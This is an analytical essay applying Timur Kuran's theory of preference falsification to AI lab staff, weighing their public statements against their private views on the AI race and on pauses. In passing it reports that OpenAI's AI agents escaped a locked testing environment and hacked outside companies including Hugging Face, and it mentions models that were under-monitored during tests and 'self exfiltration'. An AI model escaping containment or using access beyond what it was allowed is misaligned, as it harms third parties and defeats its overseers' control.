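# Preference falsification and the gap between AI lab staff's public and private views

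## What is preference falsification?

Preference falsification means misreporting one's views under perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in a 1987 article, "Chameleon Voters and Public Choice", and worked out its consequences most fully in his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. His main cases were citizens who cheered communist governments they despised, low-caste Indians who upheld the caste system, and Americans who kept their doubts about affirmative action to themselves.

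The same question now comes up about employees of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them publicly support a strategy that their employers say carries grave risks, and they work among colleagues who support it too. If many privately disagree, governments, journalists and the public are relying on testimony that is weaker evidence than it appears.

### The labs and their strategies

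A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Leaders of several of these companies have said that the technology could do enormous harm, up to human extinction, and so have had to explain why they build it anyway. One answer is that having its own powerful models lets a company influence the technology, by doing safety research on them and advising governments that take it seriously. Another is that releasing AI in steps lets people find the faults of weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. The third answer, which most strongly justifies speed, is that somebody will build such AI regardless, so a careful company should stay at the front to keep less careful rivals from leading. Staff often have to defend these positions to recruits, reporters and uneasy friends. An employee who does so may believe what she says,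 or she may privately think that her company mostly makes the race faster. She may also find her employer's talk of catastrophe overblown but see no advantage in telling her colleagues that.

### Kuran's definitions

In his 1987 article, quoted in the blog post *Quick Take*, Kuran counted a publicly stated policy preference as falsified if it differed from the one the person would give "in a secret ballot". His 1995 book, quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*, uses slightly different wording: a person's public preference is the one he conveys to others, and his private preference is "what he would express in the absence of social pressures".

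The two versions differ in some cases. A secret ballot keeps others from seeing a person's answer, but someone who has learned to feel ashamed of an opinion may still feel pressure to hide it. The ballot version has a great advantage because researchers can actually run a secret ballot. Applied to the staff of AI companies, it defines a person's private view as what she would say if no one could connect the answer to her, and her public view as what she says when others can.

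Econlib reports that Northwestern University researchers confidentially interviewed 1,452 students at Northwestern and the University of Michigan. Eighty-eight percent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. This suggests that falsification is common on campus. But an interviewer still hears the answers in a confidential interview, so students may have shaded them to suit the interviewer.

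For groups, Kuran defines public opinion as the distribution of public preferences and private opinion as the distribution of private ones. In ordinary speech, "public opinion" often means the result of an anonymous poll, which Kuran would call an estimate of private opinion. Public and private opinion can differ almost completely. The Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak for *Doctor Zhivago*, though its members widely admired both him and the novel. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein highlights the case in *Private Truths, Public Lies*, his review of Kuran's book in The New Republic.

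People who falsify a preference usually have to make it believable. Someone who pretends to favour trade quotas has to offer facts and arguments for them and keep quiet about the facts against them. Kuran uses the term knowledge falsification for hiding or misstating what one knows, usually to support a falsified preference. At an AI company, an engineer might endorse a release date she thinks is too early, then tell people that the safety tests went well when she knows the team cut them short. Her false account of the tests probably does outsiders more harm than her false endorsement, because they can form their own preferences about how fast AI should arrive but cannot find out for themselves what happened in the tests. Kuran also thought that if enough people hide enough knowledge for long enough, the group's private views can shift too.

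In his New Republic review of *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Sunstein disputes the title's implication that the private view is the real one. He points out that what people say in public can reflect what they hold to be right on reflection, while the private preference may seem selfish or shameful even to the person who has it. The objection applies to AI staff with little change. An engineer's private dread late at night is not obviously a better guide to her judgement than the case she makes to colleagues who can correct her. Falsification is therefore best understood as a fact about why a person says something, which leaves open whether her public or private view is wiser.

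Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, note that hardly anyone hides an opinion from everybody, so a purely private preference is an idealisation that makes the model tractable. They describe a falsifier as someone who actively expresses contradictory preferences as she moves between reference networks, the groups whose expectations she lives by. Falsification in this sense can be observed by comparing what a person tells a company meeting with what she tells her friends. The comparison doesn't settle which audience hears her sincere view, because a researcher whose friends all think AI companies are reckless has social reasons to sound worried around them.

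### When falsifying pays

In Kuran's model, a person with a private preference *x* has to decide whether to state *x* or something else. She weighs three things for each possible statement *y*.

Intrinsic utility, *I*, is what she stands to gain or lose through the effect of her statement on the outcome, such as a change in the company's policy. Reputational utility, *R*, is what she gains or loses through other people's reactions to the statement. Expressive utility, *E*, is the satisfaction of having said what she thinks, and it shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. Her total is the sum:

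U(*y*) = I(*y*) + R(*y*) + E(*y*, *x*)

Falsifying pays when some statement other than the truth gives a higher total than the truth does. If her words make no difference to the outcome, the first term is the same whatever she says and drops out. What remains is a comparison:

R(*y*) − R(*x*) > E(*x*, *x*) − E(*y*, *x*)

The left side is how much more she gains in reputation from the false statement than from the true one. The right side is her discomfort at saying what she does not think. She falsifies her preference when the left side is larger.

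In an invented example, an engineer at a frontier lab privately thinks that the company should slow down. If she endorses the company's strategy in front of colleagues, she gains 5 units of standing compared with voicing her doubt, but loses 3 units of self-respect. Endorsing leaves her 2 ahead, so she endorses. Then a researcher she trusts asks what she thinks of the strategy in a survey that cannot identify her. Endorsing it there would gain her no standing, but she would still lose 3 units of self-respect because she would know that she had lied, so she tells the truth.

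She will answer the survey honestly only if she finds its anonymity credible enough. If she puts the chance of exposure at *p*, the expected reward for lying is 5*p*, which exceeds 3 once *p* passes 60 percent. With so little at stake, she will answer honestly even if she thinks exposure is as likely as not. If she had 30 units of standing to protect, any chance of exposure above 10 percent would be enough to make her lie.

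The expressive term distinguishes Kuran's model from one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people get nothing from integrity and switch sides as soon as they benefit from doing so. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) compares the two. If Tullock were right, the Shah of Iran's supporters should have deserted him together in 1978–79. Many did, but some held out at great peril, even after he had fallen. Kuran explains that those who most strongly preferred the Shah had the most integrity to lose by pretending otherwise. In his formula, this loss grows with the distance between a person's private and public positions. An engineer who thinks her company's strategy slightly worse than the alternative gives up little by praising it, while one who thinks it reckless gives up a great deal. This suggests that mild doubters will be the easiest to keep in line and also the hardest to detect.

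The reputational term for a given side grows with the number of people who publicly take it, since they provide the friendship and support. The benefit of staying silent can therefore fall as others speak up, which is how Kuran explains sudden revolutions. Preference falsification doesn't require a secret police. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk suggested to Kuran that people mostly worry about how they will look at the next dinner party. Kuran replied that heavier penalties and dinner parties both matter, partly because an academic stigmatized at work may lose friends too.

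People can also take a public position between the full truth and the full company line. Kuran's 1989 paper assumed that anyone who stood between the two camps got no reputational reward, which he called an extreme simplification. The book relaxes this assumption. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates it with a person whose true position is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and who would get the warmest response by declaring 70. He may say 30 if he cares little about reputation and 70 if he cares about little else, but he will more likely say something in between. At an AI company, someone taking a middle position might say, "I have concerns, but I trust the people in charge." That may be exactly what the speaker thinks, or the speaker may be more critical in private.

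Rasmusen complained that Kuran mostly takes these quantities as given. He observed that many people do not care about expressing themselves, which would mean they lose almost nothing by misstating their views and would endorse a position for a trivial reward. Others may go along with a group because they trust its judgement more than their own, as diners in a Korean restaurant let one person order for the table. An employee who defers in that way has no hidden dissent for a survey to find. The model is useful for distinguishing motives and predicting which way a change in conditions will push people, but it cannot tell us a person's private view from the rewards she faces.

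### When one person's word matters

Kuran's decision to drop the first term, the effect of speaking on the outcome, is the step that applies least well to AI companies. He justified it by the number of people involved. In his 1989 model, power depends on a weighted average of everyone's public preferences. A lieutenant stationed in the capital has more weight than a peasant in a remote region, but there are many lieutenants, and even the most influential ordinary individual has a tiny share of the total. Knowing this, each person treats the political outcome as settled and thinks only about reputation and integrity.

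Ross and Wang treat the omission of intrinsic utility as a matter of definition. They define it as the gains and losses that don't depend on how others react to what one says, so it gives nobody a reason to say one thing over another. Kuran's 1989 argument instead depended on group size, so it can fail when the group is small. Rasmusen made this point about the book, arguing that a voter in a presidential election may speak up purely to express herself, but members of smaller groups know that their speeches and votes may well decide the matter. Kuran had acknowledged in 1987 that people sometimes oppose a popular policy because they expect to change minds, as a passage in *Quick Take* shows.

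Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slower release plan would be worth 1,000 units to anyone who shares the junior engineer's doubts. If her objection raises the chance of that plan by one in 100,000, its effect on the outcome is worth a hundredth of a unit to her, which she can ignore. If a senior researcher's objection raises the chance by one in 100, its effect is worth an expected 10 units to her. That is far more than the 2 units that she, like the engineer, would gain by conforming, so she objects.

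Seniority can also work in the opposite direction. The same researcher may believe that her influence is limited and that public criticism uses it up. If objecting to this release would lead executives to stop consulting her, and so reduce her chance of winning a later argument of equal importance by one in 50, she would lose an expected 20 units by objecting and gain 10. She therefore endorses the plan, and would do so even if she didn't care what her colleagues thought of her. Rasmusen anticipated this too, noting that a person who wants to influence an outcome may conceal how extreme her position is, or exaggerate it.

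Researchers would have trouble distinguishing her from the junior engineer with a survey. Anonymity protects a person's influence as well as her standing, so both women would give their true opinions on the form, and both would have a gap between their anonymous and public answers. Researchers couldn't tell from the gap alone whether it came from fear of colleagues or a plan to keep influence.

Kuran's equations describe people who have not publicly committed to either side. He treated party leaders separately, as committed to their programme whatever happens. A chief executive who founded her company on the premise that it must stay at the front is more like those leaders than like the engineer.

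### Pluralistic ignorance

Preference falsification is something an individual does, while pluralistic ignorance is a state of a group in which most members misjudge what most of the others privately think. People often confuse the two because preference falsification so readily produces pluralistic ignorance.

In an imaginary team of ten, seven members privately doubt the company's strategy, but all ten endorse it at meetings. Each doubter hears only support from the other nine. If she takes it at face value, she concludes that she is the only doubter, though she is in the majority. She then expects all nine to sincerely oppose any objection, which gives her another reason to keep quiet, and her silence misleads the other six doubters in the same way. In *Now out of Never*, his 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran described the same effect across whole countries.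 He wrote that by suppressing their dislike of their governments, East Europeans "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of a successful uprising.

Either condition can exist without the other. Ross and Wang give the standard example of American college students who overestimate how much their classmates drink. Nobody requires these students to say that heavy drinking is good, and many have no settled view to falsify. The reverse case is a team whose members have all confided in one another. They know that most of them doubt the strategy, but they still praise it in front of the chief executive. The team of ten would learn something from a published, honest count of private views, but the second team would not, and its members would still be under pressure to praise the strategy.

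Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, tested the connection in an experiment that controlled what people privately wanted. In one version, groups of 12 players repeatedly chose between X and Y in public. A player's earnings rose with the share of the group that made the same choice, at a rate of 9 if the player chose their privately assigned option and 3 if they chose the other. Everyone was first assigned X, and then the players' assigned preferences switched to Y one at a time.

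The payoffs reproduce Kuran's trade-off on a small scale. The first player to prefer Y goes along with the rest because doing so earns her 3 × 12/12, or 3, while being the only one to say Y would earn her 9 × 1/12, or 0.75. Once four players prefer Y and all four say so, each earns 9 × 4/12, or 3, and would drop to 2.25 by going back to X. Honesty then earns more, provided that each of the four expects the other three to be honest too.

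In some sessions the players knew exactly when preferences would change. In others the timing was random, so players were unsure how many others now agreed with them. Duffy and Lafky found that when members of a new majority did not know of one another, public support for the old option could outlast its private support. It was uncommon for a whole group to stay with an option that most members no longer preferred, but this happened when the rewards for conformity were high enough. The experiment used money in place of conviction, so it provides little evidence about how often engineers or anyone else will hide a belief they care about. It does show that a hidden majority can persist without censorship or threats if the rewards for agreeing with the group are high and members cannot see how many others share their view.

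## When does a gap between what lab staff say and what they think count as falsification?

A critic who accuses a lab employee of falsifying her preferences has to show that she has a private view on the question, that she misrepresents it in public, and that she does so because of how she expects other people to react. Critics often establish one of these and assume the other two.

Some of the most useful cases come from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum used by many people who worry about AI's risks. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (September 2025), Ishual and Bagiński addressed people who had joined labs to make AI safer but thought the race between the labs unacceptably dangerous. They urged these employees to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. Several lab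 employees replied in the comments, and they differed on whether they wanted a halt.

### Is there a private view to hide?

Some employees have not made up their minds. Drake Thomas, who works on a capabilities team at Anthropic (one that makes its models more powerful), has written that he spent a while considering whether taking the job was good for the world, and that he is still considering it. He hoped to notice when the reasons for a job no longer hold, like Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany had given up on a bomb. An employee who is still undecided may defend her company to a sceptical friend and later question it to a loyal colleague. She has no settled view to misrepresent, so she would misrepresent herself only if she claimed to be sure.

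Pressure can also shape a person's views before there is anything to conceal. In an exchange about his own biases, Thomas named his social circle, his stable and prestigious job, his wish not to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being in the know. He thought the value of his Anthropic shares mattered far less. An employee persuaded by such influences believes what she says, so she isn't falsifying her views, but her testimony may be as unreliable as that of someone who is.

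Thomas found it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were jointly deceiving staff about the company's mission. He thought it much more plausible that they sometimes reported things selectively, in ways that don't feel like deception to the person doing it. Kuran's term "knowledge falsification" fits a manager who knows that a safety test went badly and hides it, but not one who has convinced himself that the bad result was a fluke. The second manager's account is equally wrong, but he isn't hiding anything he believes.

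### Does the public statement misrepresent it?

Kuran defined a public preference as the one a person conveys to others, so silence counts as falsification only when it conveys a preference. An engineer who never posts about AI policy has told the public nothing about her views on it. But if her manager asks in a meeting whether anyone objects to a release date, and she does but keeps quiet, everyone in the room will assume she supports it.

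Ishual and Bagiński include a dialogue based on Ishual's conversations with friends. In it, Ishual asks a friend at a lab to say publicly that an international agreement to end the race would be better. The friend answers that this would mean losing face with colleagues and perhaps getting fired. The friend apparently holds that view and certainly feels pressure not to state it, but has said nothing false. This is better described as self-censorship than as preference falsification, unless the friend goes on to tell colleagues that the race is fine.

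Missing signatures are weaker evidence still, because they don't show why people didn't sign. A follow-up post, *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, answers the objections of people who agreed with a statement supporting a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) but declined to sign it. Some did not want to put themselves forward. Others wanted different wording, doubted that they counted as experts, or would not support a permanent ban. The organisers had mostly approached researchers outside the frontier labs.

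People can sign a statement despite serious reservations about it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlighted signatories with such reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

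Sawyer published his doubts beside his name. If he had kept them quiet because his whole team was signing, his signature would have overstated his support. Such pressure is easy to imagine at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed. In the copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked there. An Anthropic employee who privately thought the fears were overblown might have found it easier to sign than to explain why she hadn't. Across all the companies, 267 people signed anonymously, which hid their names but did not misstate their views.

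Speakers also choose what to stress. A safety researcher who spends an hour on a promising technique and a minute on the chance of disaster may only be answering the questions she was sent. Her emphasis is misleading if it gives listeners a wrong idea of her views on what they wanted to know about, and she could foresee that it would. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company on a podcast is not fully speaking their mind. He conceded that people who watched a recent interview of his without assuming this might draw some wrong conclusions.

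Nanda's advice amounts to treating the interview as a role, like a press officer's. People don't take a press officer's praise for her company as a statement of her own views, so it doesn't misrepresent what she thinks. This defence is weaker for a researcher, because journalists and legislators usually consult researchers for their personal judgement.

Outsiders can also mistake disagreement between colleagues for insincerity. Two OpenAI employees disagreed in the comments under the LessWrong post. Leo Gao repeated his view that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone seems really bad, and wished people could coordinate to avoid it. A colleague felt good about speeding up AI at OpenAI and thought the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny. The colleague would not support a pause, partly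 because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and partly because computing power would accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden leap in AI when it ended. A reporter who heard Gao in private and his colleague on a stage might wrongly conclude that OpenAI staff say one thing in public and think another.

The same caution applies when a whole company seems inconsistent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accused tech companies of a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If he is right, the company is inconsistent, but that would not show that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was insincere when he wrote in the same week that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd.

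One person's statements can look contradictory when they address different questions. Gao's colleague opposed a pause on AI but would happily have supported agreeing in advance to ban dangerous superintelligence. Nanda declined to call for a ban in 2025, and his name appears on the *Pacing the Frontier* list in 2026. The 2026 statement is a request for the means to slow AI down, which is much less than a ban, so his name there doesn't show that he was hiding support for a ban in 2025.

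### Does pressure explain the difference?

People also change what they say because they have learned something. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on July 21, 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and later said that developers might have to pace AI development. An employee who defended rapid AI development in June and signed *Pacing the Frontier* at the end of July may have had no doubts to hide until the news frightened her. Comparing what she told different audiences in the same month is a better test for falsification.

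Evidence that staff are under pressure also doesn't prove that they are falsifying their views. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an unnamed former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Some people whose work goes through such a review will agree with their employer anyway.

Nanda acknowledged that a public call for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy people at Google and reduce his influence there. But he also said that he disagreed with the proposal. He thought a ban was politically out of reach and likely to be badly implemented, and he did not think safe AI was so hard to achieve that every other plan would fail. If those reasons are sincere, he would decline to campaign for a ban even if nobody at Google would mind. To show that he was falsifying his views, a critic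 would need evidence that he would say something different if speaking out did not affect his standing at Google.

### "I wish all labs would stop, but I will keep working here"

Many accusations of hypocrisy are aimed at lab employees who say the AI race is terrible but keep taking part in it. Their words and actions are consistent if they have a conditional preference, one that depends on what others do.

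Suppose there are only two labs, and an employee of Lab A scores each outcome by how good she thinks it would be for the world. The numbers are invented.

| | Lab B stops | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stops** | 10 | 0 |
| **Lab A continues** | 6 | 3 |

She most wants both labs to stop (10). She thinks the worst outcome is for Lab A, the more careful lab in her view, to stop alone and leave the field to Lab B (0). When she says "I wish all labs would stop", she is comparing both labs stopping with both continuing (3). But she expects Lab B to continue whatever Lab A does, so when she says "I will keep working here", she is comparing the 3 with the 0. Her resignation would not stop Lab A, but if she thinks the world is better off with Lab A in the lead, she has a reason to help keep it there.

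Someone who does capabilities work at Anthropic gave nearly this account in a comment on the LessWrong post. They were about 70 percent confident that a global moratorium on AI capability progress for the next few decades would be substantially better than the present course, but were much more pessimistic about one that didn't cover hardware and research into better algorithms. They also thought their own work was probably good on balance, because it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, though they counted speeding up AI as a downside. They would probably have quit if large numbers of people at other labs had felt the same way and been ready to act on it.

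To add that last remark to the table, suppose that Lab B will certainly continue if Lab A does, but will stop with probability *q* if Lab A stops first. Stopping is then worth 10*q* to the employee and continuing is worth 3, so she should want Lab A to stop if *q* is above 30 percent. People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about whether a lab should stop, because one puts *q* at 10 percent and the other at 40. They can also disagree about the value of 0 for the outcome where Lab A stops and Lab B continues. Someone who thinks Lab A's presence mainly makes the race look respectable won't expect its departure to be a disaster.

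In this table, the employee would want Lab A to stop if she were sure that Lab B would, since 10 is more than 6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* applies the term to speaking out, which also works best if others join in. Axios described the labs as in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops. Changing the 6 to a 12 turns the table into a prisoner's dilemma, provided that Lab B's payoffs mirror Lab A's. An employee might choose the higher number because she trusts her own lab to use a monopoly well. She would still sincerely prefer both labs stopping to both continuing, because 10 is more than 3, but she would no longer want Lab A to stop just because Lab B had.

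"We would stop if the others did" is a stronger claim than "I wish everyone would stop", and it can be false when the weaker claim is true. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly called for a way to coordinate a slowdown or pause. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, its condition was that major developers and governments agree to stop at the same time, under a system that could be independently verified. A lab would want that condition whether it faced a stag hunt, where verification reassures everyone, or a prisoner's dilemma, where it catches anyone who cheats. The condition is reasonable, but it does not show whether Anthropic would stop without it if its rivals did.

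A conditional preference misleads listeners when the speaker regularly leaves out the first half in public. Suppose that the employee of Lab A tells recruits, reporters and legislators that she works there because careful people should be at the frontier, and tells only her friends that she wishes someone would shut the race down. Everything she says in public is true, but her listeners will still conclude that she finds the race acceptable, because people who think an industry should stop usually stay out of it or say so. She meets all three conditions for falsification if she leaves out her wish because her colleagues would think less of her, but not if she leaves it out of one technical talk because nobody asked.

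*Richard Ngo's Shortform* shows how easily someone can leave out part of their view. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, had criticised the culture of campaigns for an AI pause. In a later reply, he mentioned in passing that he too would like AI development to go more slowly. A reader who had seen only the criticism could have guessed that he didn't want a slowdown.

The omission also affects what other employees decide. If half of the researchers at Lab B would welcome a joint stop but never say so, the employee of Lab A can't know this and sets *q* too low. They make the same mistake about her. This pluralistic ignorance between companies can keep both labs racing when enough people in each would support an agreement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that in signing *Pacing the Frontier* he wanted to help establish common knowledge that coordination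 may be needed, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it. Gao's comment on the same statement includes both halves of the conditional preference, that people must coordinate to slow the race down and that no one is willing to stop alone.

Saying both halves can still leave doubt about what someone thinks. In the comments on the LessWrong post, Nanda argued that Gao's wish for coordination was so mild, read literally, that someone who opposed any government ban could agree with it. Another commenter thought it plainly meant that the labs should not be racing now. By the summer of 2026, expressing the wish also carried little risk at some labs. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language of *Pacing the Frontier*, so an OpenAI employee who signed it was hardly defying her employer. She would have risked more by saying that OpenAI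 should slow down even if nobody else did.

### Could anything refute the charge?

A critic can make the charge of falsification impossible to disprove by counting everything an employee says as evidence for it. The critic can read her praise for the company's strategy as conformity, her admission of a worry as a sign of her real opinion, and her denial that she is hiding anything as proof that she is under great pressure. Nanda told readers that they could treat his refusal to speak out as grounds for suspicion, but asked them to remember that he might simply disagree.

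A denial supports the charge of falsification only if people who are falsifying deny it more often than people who are sincere. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an employee is hiding her view, and that 90 percent of people who are hiding their views would deny it, along with 98 percent of people who are not. These numbers are invented, but it seems right that falsifiers would deny it less often, since a few will confess. After the employee's denial, the chance that she is hiding her view is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.686), or about 28 percent, so her denial is very weak evidence that she is sincere.

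Treating silence as a sign of guilt would also make staff's public statements less reliable as evidence of what they think. The LessWrong post urged readers to be deeply sceptical of the motives of people who join labs without speaking out. One commenter predicted that if this became the norm, people would often face peer pressure to make extreme statements. Some employees would then denounce the AI race to avoid losing friends, and outsiders would have reason to doubt the critics' sincerity too.

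A fair version of the charge says in advance what would count against it. For a given group of staff, it would lose support if:

- they gave much the same answers under their own names as in a survey whose anonymity they trusted;
- people who had left, and had no shares or contract terms to protect, mostly went on saying what they had said as employees;
- messages that they never expected outsiders to read matched their public statements;
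- the forecasts that they used for their own decisions matched the ones that they gave in public;
- criticism became safer and their public views hardly moved.

The charge of preference falsification fits a few individuals badly. The Anthropic commenter who favoured a moratorium reported regularly saying so inside the company without suffering much for it, though they did not expect the same to be true at other labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), personally put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Axios quotes him as adding that Anthropic is trying its best but does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. It is hard to see what harsher private view he could be withholding to protect his employer. But people who volunteer such opinions under their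 own names are probably the ones who feel the least pressure, so we can infer little from them about colleagues who have kept quiet.

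## What pressures lead staff to withhold or soften their views?

For staff at a frontier lab, the reputational payoff in Kuran's model can include permission to give interviews, a say in how the company trains its models, and valuable shares. Some staff also keep quiet because they think speaking candidly would hurt a cause or employer they believe in. Staff have described a few of these pressures in detail, but others are mostly inferred from how the companies employ people.

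### Permission to speak to the media

In the 2025 LessWrong discussion, Nanda, the safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the fullest account of how a lab can limit what its researchers tell the press. He was in a long argument with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development.

Nanda guessed that large companies let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only while they trust them not to say anything that would make a damaging headline. Communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast, which makes it hard for a guest to embarrass the company even once. The host has a reason to accept the edits because he wants to interview other people from the same lab. A researcher who causes trouble anyway probably won't get permission again. A guest can still make an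 alarming point in jargon, for example by talking about a model's "self exfiltration" when she means that it might escape from the data centre. Nanda tries to say only true things in interviews and avoids topics where he can't say anything worthwhile.

This was his general impression of how big companies behave, and he did not cite a written policy at Google. He also thought it affected only the small fraction of safety researchers who appear in the media, but those are the researchers outsiders hear. If a company can edit an interview, listeners can't conclude that the guest had no criticism just because the published version contains none.

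Soares wanted researchers to mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that the whole situation is ridiculous and stopping would be better, then return to the technical conversation. His model was Cato the Elder, the Roman senator remembered for ending speeches on any subject with a demand to destroy Carthage. Nanda expected a researcher who did this to lose permission to speak to the media, perhaps after a warning. He could imagine a company firing someone who ignored instructions and repeatedly went on prominent podcasts to say inflammatory things, but he wasn't confident that it would even then.

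Soares accepted that a company could reasonably object to an employee who denounced the industry for two hours on show after show. A passing remark about the danger seemed different to him, since heads of labs and some of the field's most eminent scientists were already calling the situation dangerous. He thought a company that punished such a remark would be "alignmentwashing", or using its alignment researchers to make reckless work look responsible, and that a researcher in that position would probably do better to leave and tell the public why.

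### Influence inside the company

Nanda and Soares also disagreed about whether a worried researcher does more good by holding back in public. Nanda opposed a ban, but he argued that even someone who favoured one should hesitate to campaign for it from inside a lab.

Nanda first argues that one more voice would add little. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, had already issued stark warnings, and the labs' chief executives had not joined him in calling the race madness. Many safety researchers sincerely opposed a halt, so legislators who listened to all of them would still hear experts disagreeing. Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees were willing to call for one.

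He thought the harm would fall on safety researchers as a group. Executives who had to deal with the bad press might come to see them all as radical troublemakers and listen to them less on important decisions. He was sure this had already happened to some extent, because leaders at other labs had watched several waves of safety staff leave OpenAI and had seen its board try to remove Altman. He also warned against judging a lab's openness to safety work by its press office, whose job is to protect the company's image. Insiders have to persuade engineers to adopt safer training methods and executives to delay a release, and neither group decides who may go on a podcast.

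Soares thought Nanda underrated how much outsiders infer from silence. Legislators who hear people at the labs describe grave risks and then see them carry on may conclude that they don't believe their own warnings. He argued that to be credible, staff should follow those warnings with a plea to shut down every lab, including their own, and explain that they are only doing this work because others are allowed to. He found the absence of this plea conspicuous, and several elected officials had told him the same. He feared a self-fulfilling prophecy in which staff keep quiet because they expect governments to do nothing, and their silence is part of why governments do nothing.

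He thought that as few as twelve respected people speaking up inside one lab would begin to change what their colleagues felt able to say. His argument didn't depend on a halt being achievable, since he expected governments that understood the danger to respond a little more sanely in many other ways. He also argued that policymakers would notice if all the alignment researchers resigned in protest, because companies use alignment research to justify continuing. Nanda doubted this, because plenty of ordinary work, such as teaching models to follow vague instructions or to stop flattering users, could look like alignment research to a policymaker, and most of the people who do it would stay.

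Nanda and Soares disagreed less about speaking up inside the company. Nanda recommended writing internal memos and posting the most alarming examples of AI behaviour in popular staff channels. Soares agreed that earnest attempts to change the internal culture were probably even better than public statements, at least for low-profile researchers.

Nanda and Soares disagree largely because Nanda asked what one researcher's statement would achieve, while Soares asked what happens when nearly all researchers stay silent. Both can be right, because a single statement may change nothing while the silence of hundreds leaves legislators with a false picture. The weak point in the case for restraint is that discreet influence leaves few public traces, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a quiet researcher has prevented a disaster or achieved nothing.

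One internal warning that apparently failed has become public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter to OpenAI from twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The employees said that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This case doesn't show how often internal warnings fail, because successful ones rarely make the news. But if the account is right, the employees' warning reached executives and still did not prevent the break-in.

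### Shares

Money is an obvious possible reason for staff to withhold or soften their views, though there is little direct evidence about it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without showing cause, and they could lose lucrative future payouts if it did. Transformer therefore doubts that OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy reassures them much, especially as complaints go through the legal team that would have to defend the company. This is a reasonable inference from the terms of employment, not testimony from staff who kept quiet to protect their shares.

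Thomas ranked his Anthropic shares low among his biases, but he was judging what might sway his opinions, so his ranking doesn't settle whether shares lead staff to withhold their views. Someone can form an opinion without considering her shares and still keep it to herself until the shares pay out.

Contracts can also restrict what staff say. In 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. The company said it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

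### Fear of dismissal

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and the two sides give incompatible accounts of why. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team who had coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* later took up.

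Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the inquiry that led to the firings. OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September press article about Astra, a new model whose design reportedly improves its performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. Security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin, the company reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

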